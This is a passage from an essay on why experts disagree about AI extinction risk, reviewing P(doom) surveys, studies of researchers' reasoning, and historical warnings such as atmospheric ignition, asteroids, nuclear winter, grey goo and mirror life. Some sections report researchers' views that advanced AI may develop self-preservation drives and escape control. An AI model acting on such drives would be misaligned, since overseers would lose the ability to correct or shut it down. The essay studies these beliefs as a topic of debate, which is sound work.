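Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will outperform people. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines will do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In the latest wave, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2042 and of the second only by 2098, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. The survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Since rewording the question moved the forecast by 56 years, researchers probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

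Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply. The response rate was about 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024, when 2,052 people answered invitations sent to 19,874 addresses. A reader who commented on Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. Suppose that only 30 per cent of those who ignored the 2024 invitation would have put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The share among everyone invited would then be

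0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 30 ≈ 32 per cent,

instead of 51. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Her team did check for bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This is reassuring about things like seniority or country, which the team could look up, but nobody can look up the opinions of people who never answered.

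The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. All the answers in the latest wave were given long before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026.

### The range of P(doom)

Individual researchers disagree even more widely than these averages suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates of 99 per cent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and below 1 per cent from LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill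 Humans*.

Two more estimates come from interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda said at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample.

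| Who | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Existential catastrophe | Below 1% |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills everyone within a decade | About 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction | At least 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | About 50% |
| Yampolskiy | Existential catastrophe | 99% |

Several of these people say 10 per cent without agreeing. Hinton's figure covers one decade. If the same risk applied to every decade from 2026 to 2100, the total would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54 per cent, which is closer to Irving's coin toss than to the median researcher. (Hinton may of course think that most of the danger lies in the next ten years.)

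Experts' estimates may also differ because they make different guesses about what governments will do. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from the spread that AI researchers can't agree on anything, which leaves outsiders without a consensus to trust. One of his readers replied that some optimists must be counting on governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates depend on regulation, and it would be a mistake to cite them as a reason not to regulate. A survey could separate experts' views of the technology from their expectations about regulation by asking for one estimate with strict rules and another without them.

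### Extinction among other concerns

Researchers in the AI Impacts survey also rated their concern about various scenarios over the next 30 years. In the latest wave, 83 per cent thought AI making it easier to spread false information warranted substantial or extreme concern. 77 per cent thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

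Extinction ranks even lower among researchers' concerns when the survey question is open-ended. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict the 51 per cent who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or disempowerment, because a person can think misinformation nearly certain and extinction merely possible. But a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enormous by ordinary standards, and one might expect someone who really believed in it to mention it first. Either the two surveys reached rather different people, or many researchers give a number when asked for one and otherwise seldom think about it, in which case the hypothesis may not be very "live" for them, in James's terms.

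*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They judged that, if things carry on as they are, 18 of the risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. These estimates look far more alarming at first, but a "catastrophic" outcome here could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is a thousandth of the loss in the earlier decision-threshold example. The study also used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Experts can learn from each other this way, but they can also copy each other, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first.

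Researchers who worry about extinction don't all want to slow down. When AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one, and 29 per cent the current one. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and nearly 40 per cent thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll can't show that opinion has changed since 2024, because it was conducted online and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of more than nine points.

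The public is more pessimistic about AI than the experts are. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts.

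In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71 per cent of the forecasts. They seem to fear AI strongly despite having low expectations of how quickly it will advance.

The YouGov figure is also hard to interpret, because "somewhat likely" can mean very different things to different people. In the same poll, 85 per cent of people who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so saying that AI may well destroy humanity evidently doesn't stop people from using it.

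### Familiarity with safety research

Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning to find out why experts disagree about AI risk. The 111 who responded, mostly academics, rated their agreement with nine statements taken from common objections to AI safety.

About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least 20 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve researchers' attention. The 77 per cent figure therefore does not measure how alarmed respondents were.

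Field found that some answers tended to go together. People who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think we can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry. He calls this the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view. He describes these as two distinct worldviews, but correlations alone don't show that there are two separate camps, because most people could be somewhere in the middle. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but most people are close to average in both.

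Field also tested whether respondents knew AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal is. Field claims in his abstract that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of it, but in his results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16 per cent who knew a little. So at least 37 per cent had heard of the idea, and probably a good many more.

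The least worried respondents were the least familiar with terms such as "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors). Among those who knew that term, 15 per cent thought that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

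There are several reasons to doubt this. Worry may lead people to read the arguments, and not the other way round, which is also a problem for the complaint that optimists haven't read them. The comparison is also affected by a few safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that paid for Field's study. Their average answers are consistent with a group of only seven people, and an average of 1.29 out of 5 on the off-switch statement means that none of the seven agreed with it. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent to roughly 22. The gap would remain, but it would be based on about 20 people.

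Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Some 51 per cent agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, though most of them barely knew the phrase. Another term on the list, "coherent extrapolated volition", comes from a 2004 paper by Yudkowsky, and only 8 per cent knew it well or fairly well. A test like this partly measures whether someone has spent time among people who use these terms.

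Field ran a small experiment on the effect of reading. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages, then repeated the nine statements. One passage was by Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist who takes the danger seriously, and another was an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but the change was not statistically significant, and different passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Respondents also couldn't learn much from a few minutes with an excerpt. However, the self-described experts at the Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied did not become more worried after a whole evening.

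Some respondents had clearly understood a passage and rejected it. One complained that the writer had naively extended a line on a graph, and another that the passage offered drama but no evidence. More reading would probably not persuade them, but an experimental result might.

### Reasoning chains from a podcast

In their study of the Lex Fridman podcast, Koçak and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement without running a survey. They had language models summarise what each guest from 2018 to 2026 thought about AI's risks. Two models then independently broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. It labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement.

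This produced 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions about existential risk. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except those from the same speaker, gives 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82 per cent of these pairs as contradictory, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions. The figure was 37 per cent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 per cent for its effect on human relationships. So optimists and pessimists usually do disagree about existential risk, but on jobs they are often talking about different things.

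LeCun, for example, concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable through gradual development and countermeasures, while Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. The table lists some of the premises behind each conclusion.

| Kind of premise | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs | A perpetual motion machine is impossible; no complex software has stayed free of bugs for ever; an existential risk allows no second chance |
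| Forecast | People will have AI assistants at least as smart as an AI that tries to persuade them | AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet malicious people |
| Cause | The assistants will block manipulation like a spam filter; breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead | To guarantee safety, people would have to keep the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more |
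| Definition | | Permanent control amounts to a "perpetual safety machine" |

LeCun has three separate arguments for his conclusion, one of which combines his points about assistants and the historical pattern. Yampolskiy's premises form a single argument. He compares permanent control to perpetual motion and adds that software always has bugs and that AI will keep changing. He concludes that a fatal failure must eventually come because nobody gets to correct it. He never said that no complex software has stayed free of bugs, but the models added that premise because his argument needs it.

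The models then identified where the two chains conflict and set aside any conflict that would disappear if a more basic one were settled, which left three. LeCun and Yampolskiy both think extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AIs could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second try.

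The other pairs follow a similar pattern. On average, 40 per cent of basic disagreements about existential risk were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about facts and 11 per cent about values. Facts made up about 39 per cent of the premises, so people mentioned them often but argued about them comparatively little. The participants in the adversarial collaboration had also disagreed mainly about what AI will do.

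The most common causal stories match Field's two views. Pessimists most often said that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for humans. Some optimists said that AI lacks dangerous drives because engineers design it, whereas human drives evolved. So two very different methods lead to the same question of whether AI is more like a product or a species.

Pessimistic conclusions about AI in general rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47. This difference is very weak support for the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier observation that worried experts put more trust in long arguments. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may simply have felt that they needed to explain more.

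Other results depend on judgments that a reader could reasonably dispute. One could agree both with Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee safety for ever and with LeCun that people overstate the risk, as most airline passengers would about flying. If the models counted many such pairs as contradictions, the 82 per cent figure is too high. The models also classified the question about past countermeasures as factual, although it is a choice of reference class. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they checked the chains against model-written summaries and did not check the later labelling of disagreements.

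The study also covers only one podcast, whose guests were chosen by its host. The 9,182 pairs come from just 193 conclusions, though Koçak and colleagues allow for this in their statistics. An important disagreement about values may also go unspoken in conversation. Nobody on the podcast needs to argue that extinction is bad, so the topic doesn't come up, but two guests could still differ about how large a chance of extinction is worth taking for a cure for cancer.

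### Stated reasons and social causes

All these methods collect the reasons people give, which may not be what caused their beliefs. Koçak and colleagues say they study expressed reasoning and make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. Their finding that optimists and pessimists disagree about cause and effect is therefore compatible with Kahan's theory that values shape beliefs. A recording of the people in his nanotechnology experiment arguing afterwards would also have shown them disagreeing about what nanotechnology will do, and a language model would have found few disputes about values in it.

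Self-report can completely miss a social cause. The students who stayed in the smoke-filled room did so because of the other people there, but they explained their behavior by saying the smoke was steam or truth gas. A questionnaire would have recorded their answers as a disagreement about what the smoke was.

People sometimes report a social influence on their views. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Participants in the adversarial collaboration said they would change their estimates if their peers did. Such statements are useful, but we can't tell from them how common the influence is, because people who don't notice it or don't like to admit it won't mention it.

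Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive progress. The difference could arise because company researchers see unreleased systems, because people who expect explosive progress apply for those jobs, or because colleagues persuade each other. Interviewees can't tell by introspection which explanation is correct, because someone who had absorbed the view from colleagues would also say they had good technical reasons for it, and might actually have them.

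Language models are an extreme case of stating opinions that probably come from other people. Kauk put the AI Impacts extinction question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what humans have written, including published surveys, although only 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Someone who asks several chatbots about extinction may mistake answers drawn from the same few sources for agreement among independent advisers.

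Human experts may be echoing published figures too, and a survey could test this without relying on respondents to know why they answered as they did. AI Impacts could tell a random half of its next respondents that the previous median was 10 per cent and tell the others nothing. If the first group's answers clustered more closely around 10 per cent, the difference would measure how much researchers copy each other when they give a P(doom), at least in a questionnaire.

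## Five scenarios from outside AI and how scientists received them

Long before anyone surveyed AI researchers about extinction, scientists argued about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, whether an asteroid could end civilisation, and whether smoke from a nuclear war could cause a worldwide famine. They have also argued about tiny machines that might consume all living things and "mirror" bacteria that might infect most of them. Scientists received these five warnings very differently. The reasons may include who gave the warning, how anyone could test it, and what the profession would have had to give up to act on it.

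### Atmospheric ignition

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to work out whether an atomic bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a second kind of bomb, in which splitting uranium would heat deuterium (heavy hydrogen) until its nuclei fused and released even more energy. He then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei also release energy when they fuse. If that energy made neighbouring nuclei fuse too, the reaction could spread around the Earth.

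Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group and later the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the danger. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men believed they would need experiments to rule it out. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the Sun, calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer had quickly come to agree (transcript in Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

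Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a secret report in August 1946. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. The nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and these escape because air is transparent to them. For each temperature, the three men divided the energy lost by the energy produced to get a safety factor, and the fire goes out if this is above 1.

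Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that any two nuclei that hit each other hard enough would react. Even so, the safety factor fell only to about 1.6, at a temperature of around 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million. Wiescher and Langanke think the report left open a danger from much larger bombs, but its abstract rules this out too. In a larger mass of hot air, X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

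Assuming the worst is a good way to deal with model uncertainty, because a conclusion that holds under exaggerated assumptions doesn't depend on knowing the true figures. But this approach doesn't protect against a process that nobody has thought of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted that "some other less simple mode of burning" might exist, and called for further work. The overlooked reaction in the Castle Bravo test later showed that their worry was reasonable.

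The report appeared a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Before the test, the physicists had no measurements of nitrogen fusion and relied on Bethe's calculation and earlier work by Konopinski and Teller. Experimenters at Oak Ridge National Laboratory took those measurements with an accelerator in the 1950s. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses even less readily than assumed in the 1946 report.

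The most famous number in this story is probably unreliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had been willing to continue only if the chance of destroying the Earth was below a certain figure. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives that figure as three in a million, while Horgan's account gives one in three million, which is nine times lower. Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of Compton's remarks match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability and said that ignition was impossible.

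Bethe may have made the matter sound more settled than it was. In a comment that Horgan prints, the historian Alex Wellerstein says he suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down the concern people had felt in 1945. He points out that in 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation from first principles. That group reached essentially the same conclusion.

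The physicists also joked about the danger. At Trinity, Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior administrator of the project, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. Like Fermi's "Nuts!", the jokes are poor evidence of how seriously the physicists took the danger, because they had also done the calculations.

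People further from the field had less influence. Percy Bridgman, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on high pressures, warned in 1946 that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, and his main fear was that scientists would look careless and the public would turn against science. His letter reached the general in charge of the bomb project, but it is unclear whether it changed anything. In 1975 H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived the scenario in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, citing Buck's article, and got mostly scorn. He did get the computer study he had asked for, in which two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found in 1979 that the oceans could burn only if they held 20 times as much deuterium as they do and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

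Checking Teller's idea took a few physicists some time, and the result let the project continue. If the safety factor had come out at 0.9, they would have had to either give up the bomb or risk destroying the world, and we would know much more about how seriously they took the danger. They were also judging their own project in secret, so although their answer was right, nobody outside the project could check it.

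### Asteroid impact

Teller's colleagues examined his idea within days, but people laughed for years at astronomers who warned about asteroids. One reason is that nobody knew of a disaster that an asteroid had caused. That changed in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two chemists studied a layer of clay from when the dinosaurs died out. The clay held far more iridium than they expected. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea, some because they thought the extinctions had been gradual. Most of the resistance faded after 1991, when geologists identified a buried crater of the right age and size in Mexico.

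In 1991 Congress told NASA to plan a survey of asteroids, according to notes on a January 1992 meeting at Los Alamos by Morrison and Chapman, two planetary scientists who campaigned for a search. In July 1994, astronomers around the world watched fragments of a comet that had been undiscovered two years earlier hit Jupiter. In *The Big Wham*, Benford describes pieces up to 2.5 miles across and hot spots as large as the Earth.

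Scientists learned little from the comet about how often such objects hit the Earth, which they estimate mainly from craters and counts of asteroids. But it let people watch on television the kind of event that had happened in the age of the dinosaurs. If the impact on Jupiter ended the giggling, it did so partly for a psychological reason, although there was also good evidence for the danger.

In an article that year, Sagan and Ostro put the rough threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide. Its impact would release the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture, and probably kill more than a billion people. They added that the danger was well worth studying further because the research would cost so little compared with civilisation's other activities.

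Felicity Mellor, who studies how scientists communicate, is the main critic of this campaign. *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor, 2007) examines how a small group of astronomers promoted the threat and repeatedly met scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, to discuss ways of stopping an asteroid. Teller, for example, had spent years arguing for missile defences and took part in the Los Alamos meeting. Mellor argues that the astronomers told a story in which technology saves the world at the last minute, and that such a story needs a weapon. Carl Sagan shared some of her unease about the weapons, warning that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

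Mellor (2010), in *Negotiating uncertainty*, also criticises the astronomers' methods. She argues that they relied on numerical risk assessments even where these did not apply or were misleading, and that journalists mostly accepted their way of presenting the issue. Even a correct number could mislead. If an asteroid killed a billion people once every 500,000 years, the average would be 2,000 deaths a year, which sounds like the toll of a moderately dangerous industry. But no actual year would look like that average, because nearly every year would have no asteroid deaths and the rare exception would have a billion.

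The average is still useful for deciding how much to spend, which is what the astronomers wanted it for. Mellor's first argument explains how the threat gained powerful supporters. Using it to dismiss the danger itself would be the genetic fallacy, because who supports the idea has no bearing on how many asteroids there are. Her criticism of the numbers is stronger when applied to forecasts about particular asteroids. In March 1998 astronomers announced a small chance that an asteroid about a mile wide would hit the Earth in 2028, and the story made headlines around the world. Other astronomers found almost at once that the chance was practically zero. The episode led astronomers to check such forecasts before announcing them, and in 1999 they adopted a public scale of danger from 0 to 10.

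Astronomers' estimates of the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 were right at each step given what they knew, but their rise and sudden fall could look like a mistake to newspaper readers. The asteroid, discovered in December 2024, first had a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, according to *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026). The figure rose to about 3 per cent in February 2025 and then fell almost to zero. Such changes happen because new observations narrow the range of places the asteroid could be. If its possible positions on the day it passes form a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If new observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles. Once the Earth is no longer on the line, the chance drops to zero.

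Kendal and colleagues use the case to argue that governments need ready-to-use agreements on planetary defence. The technology has also advanced. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its course, as IET's *Averting Armageddon* describes. By the early 2010s, searches had already found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of them was going to hit the Earth within a century. These searches replaced an estimate about asteroids in general with knowledge of particular ones, most of it reassuring. They also brought astronomers money and telescopes, so astronomers had little reason to resist the warning once people stopped ridiculing it.

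### Nuclear winter

The Alvarez hypothesis also led to a warning about nuclear war, because if dust from an asteroid impact could darken the sky, dust from nuclear explosions might too. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning forests and cities could matter more than dust. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then estimated how much the Earth would cool. Several of them had already modelled the dust from the asteroid thought to have killed the dinosaurs, and knew about dust storms on Mars.

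In their scenario, burning cities send up soot, which absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The ground below gets dark and cold, and crops fail. They calculated that a 5,000-megaton war would lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25 degrees Celsius. Even a 100-megaton attack on cities might cause a severe chill. But their model treated the Earth as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or oceans to keep the land warm.

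The public heard about nuclear winter before most scientists could read the paper. On 30 October 1983 Sagan described it in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers across the United States. A conference opened in Washington the next day with the help of a public relations firm, and the paper came out in *Science* on 23 December. The group had shown its results to many other scientists at a closed meeting that spring, so the work had already faced some criticism. But Sagan also argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter, and opponents of disarmament saw the science as part of a campaign.

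Teller called nuclear winter uncertain and opposed basing policy on it. In a 1985 report to Congress, the US Department of Defense accepted that the effect might be real but said this strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. In 1986 the physicist Russell Seitz accused the nuclear winter group of passing off politics as science.

That year Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, published results from a model that included winds and oceans. The cooling was smaller and shorter than Sagan's group had found, more like autumn than winter. Thompson and Schneider still thought the effects on climate could be serious, though many people took their results as a refutation. A drop of a few degrees in the growing season can ruin a harvest. In 1985, a review by some 300 scientists from about 30 countries had concluded that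 hunger might threaten more people than the explosions, including people in countries that took no part in the war.

In 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires could rise high enough to disrupt farming in southern Asia. The smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere and had no such effect, as he later admitted. The failed prediction counted against his judgment about how smoke rises, but a whole city on fire might drive smoke much higher than separate oil wells burning in a desert.

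Modern climate models have mostly supported the group's claims about what would happen once the soot was high in the atmosphere. In 2007 Alan Robock, Toon and others found that the soot would stay there for years, longer than the early models had suggested. A full-scale war between the United States and Russia could cool the world by an average of about 8 degrees. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after such a war, and more than 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan.

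The dispute now is mainly about how much soot would get there. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled a war between India and Pakistan, and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and his colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a place with too little to burn. The amount of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere depends on how much fuel there is, what share of it burns, how much soot it gives off and how much of that rises above the rain. If each of these four numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of

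2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

in either direction. Better models of the climate can't remove this uncertainty, and nobody can burn a city to find out. The US National Academies reviewed the subject in 2025 and found large gaps in knowledge along the whole chain. The United Nations has appointed a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, due to report in 2027.

Atmospheric scientists had nothing to lose from action on nuclear winter, but the military and the weapons laboratories stood to lose a great deal. This may explain why the political fight was so bitter, though some of the criticism was technically sound. Mikhail Gorbachev later said the research had influenced him, which is some evidence that the warning mattered, but arsenals shrank for many reasons. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences voted not to admit Sagan. Some of his colleagues blamed resentment of his fame, and it is hard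 to know whether his work on nuclear winter played a part.

### Grey goo

Unlike Sagan's group, which could calculate with known materials, the MIT-trained engineer Eric Drexler warned about machines that nobody had built. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined "assemblers", devices the size of large molecules that would build objects atom by atom. He expected them to bring enormous benefits, including cures for diseases and very cheap goods. But an assembler that could copy itself could also get out of control and turn living things into more assemblers, which he called the "grey goo problem".

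The danger comes from repeated doubling. In Drexler's example a machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings, so by then there would be

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

machines, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. The calculation assumes that they never run out of material or energy. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes would also outweigh the Earth within two days on this assumption, and they have never come close, because their food runs out and other organisms eat them. Drexler knew this. His worry was that an artificial replicator might be tougher than anything alive and able to feed on almost anything.

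For more than a decade this was mainly a topic for enthusiasts. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought it to a wider audience with an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy was a respected computer designer whom technology had made rich, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of progress. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves and because a small group could use them without rare materials or large factories. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

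The essay came at an awkward time for nanotechnologists. In January President Bill Clinton had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative and proposed nearly $500 million for its first year. Most of the scientists who hoped for this money worked on new materials, electronics and chemistry, and had no plans to build assemblers. They had benefited from the excitement Drexler helped to create, but his disaster scenario could now reduce public support for their work.

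Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, answered in *Scientific American* in 2001 with two reasons why an assembler could not work. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and there isn't room for enough tiny fingers to control them all. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atoms they carried would stick to them. People call these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

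Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right positions, and the molecules would then react. He pointed to ribosomes, the parts of living cells that build proteins from instructions, as proof that molecular machines can build things. In an exchange printed by *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. He ended by telling Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children."

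In 2011 Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin, who study technology and its history, analysed this exchange as a struggle over who could speak for nanotechnology. The magazine belongs to the American Chemical Society and its readers are chemists, but no referees had reviewed the exchange. Kaplan and Radin call such outlets "para-scientific media" because they draw authority from scientific journals but work differently. In their account, the debate helped to place Drexler's ideas outside nanotechnology, although he had done more than anyone to popularise the word. In the week the debate appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law to fund the field. Drexler's supporters had hoped it would call for a study of whether his kind of manufacturing was possible. The final text instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a process chemists already used.

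The technical objections alone would probably have been enough to make grey goo a low priority, though they didn't show that it is impossible. Smalley's argument about fingers refuted a design that Drexler said wasn't his, and the argument about water shows that life's methods are limited but doesn't rule out other methods. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reviewed Drexler's proposals, concluded that nobody could reliably predict what such systems might achieve, and suggested funding experiments. The council was much less confident than Smalley, and its review came after the funding decisions.

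Better objections to the accident scenario came from supporters of molecular manufacturing, including Drexler himself. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that even people who wanted the technology would have no reason to build a machine that could survive outside a factory. A fixed device fed with special chemicals would be simpler and more efficient, and it couldn't run in the wild. Robert Freitas, another supporter, had calculated in 2000 that goo spreading very fast would give off enough heat for people to notice it. These objections don't rule out someone building a dangerous replicator on purpose, as Drexler and Phoenix acknowledged.

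Even without boundary work, then, grey goo would probably have ended up near the bottom of the list of worries. Boundary work probably had more effect on Drexler's wider programme, which lost its chance of official study along with grey goo. It also spared nanotechnologists from explaining in public which part of Joy's argument was wrong. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering handled the question more calmly. In 2004 they found no evidence that anyone would make self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and told regulators to look at the safety of small particles instead.

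### Mirror life

Like grey goo, mirror life would be artificial, copy itself and have few natural enemies. But bacteria already show that a machine of that size can reproduce.

Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* that such an organism could be extremely dangerous, and published a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems often recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too. The researchers thought it possible that a mirror bacterium could spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections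 in people, animals and plants.

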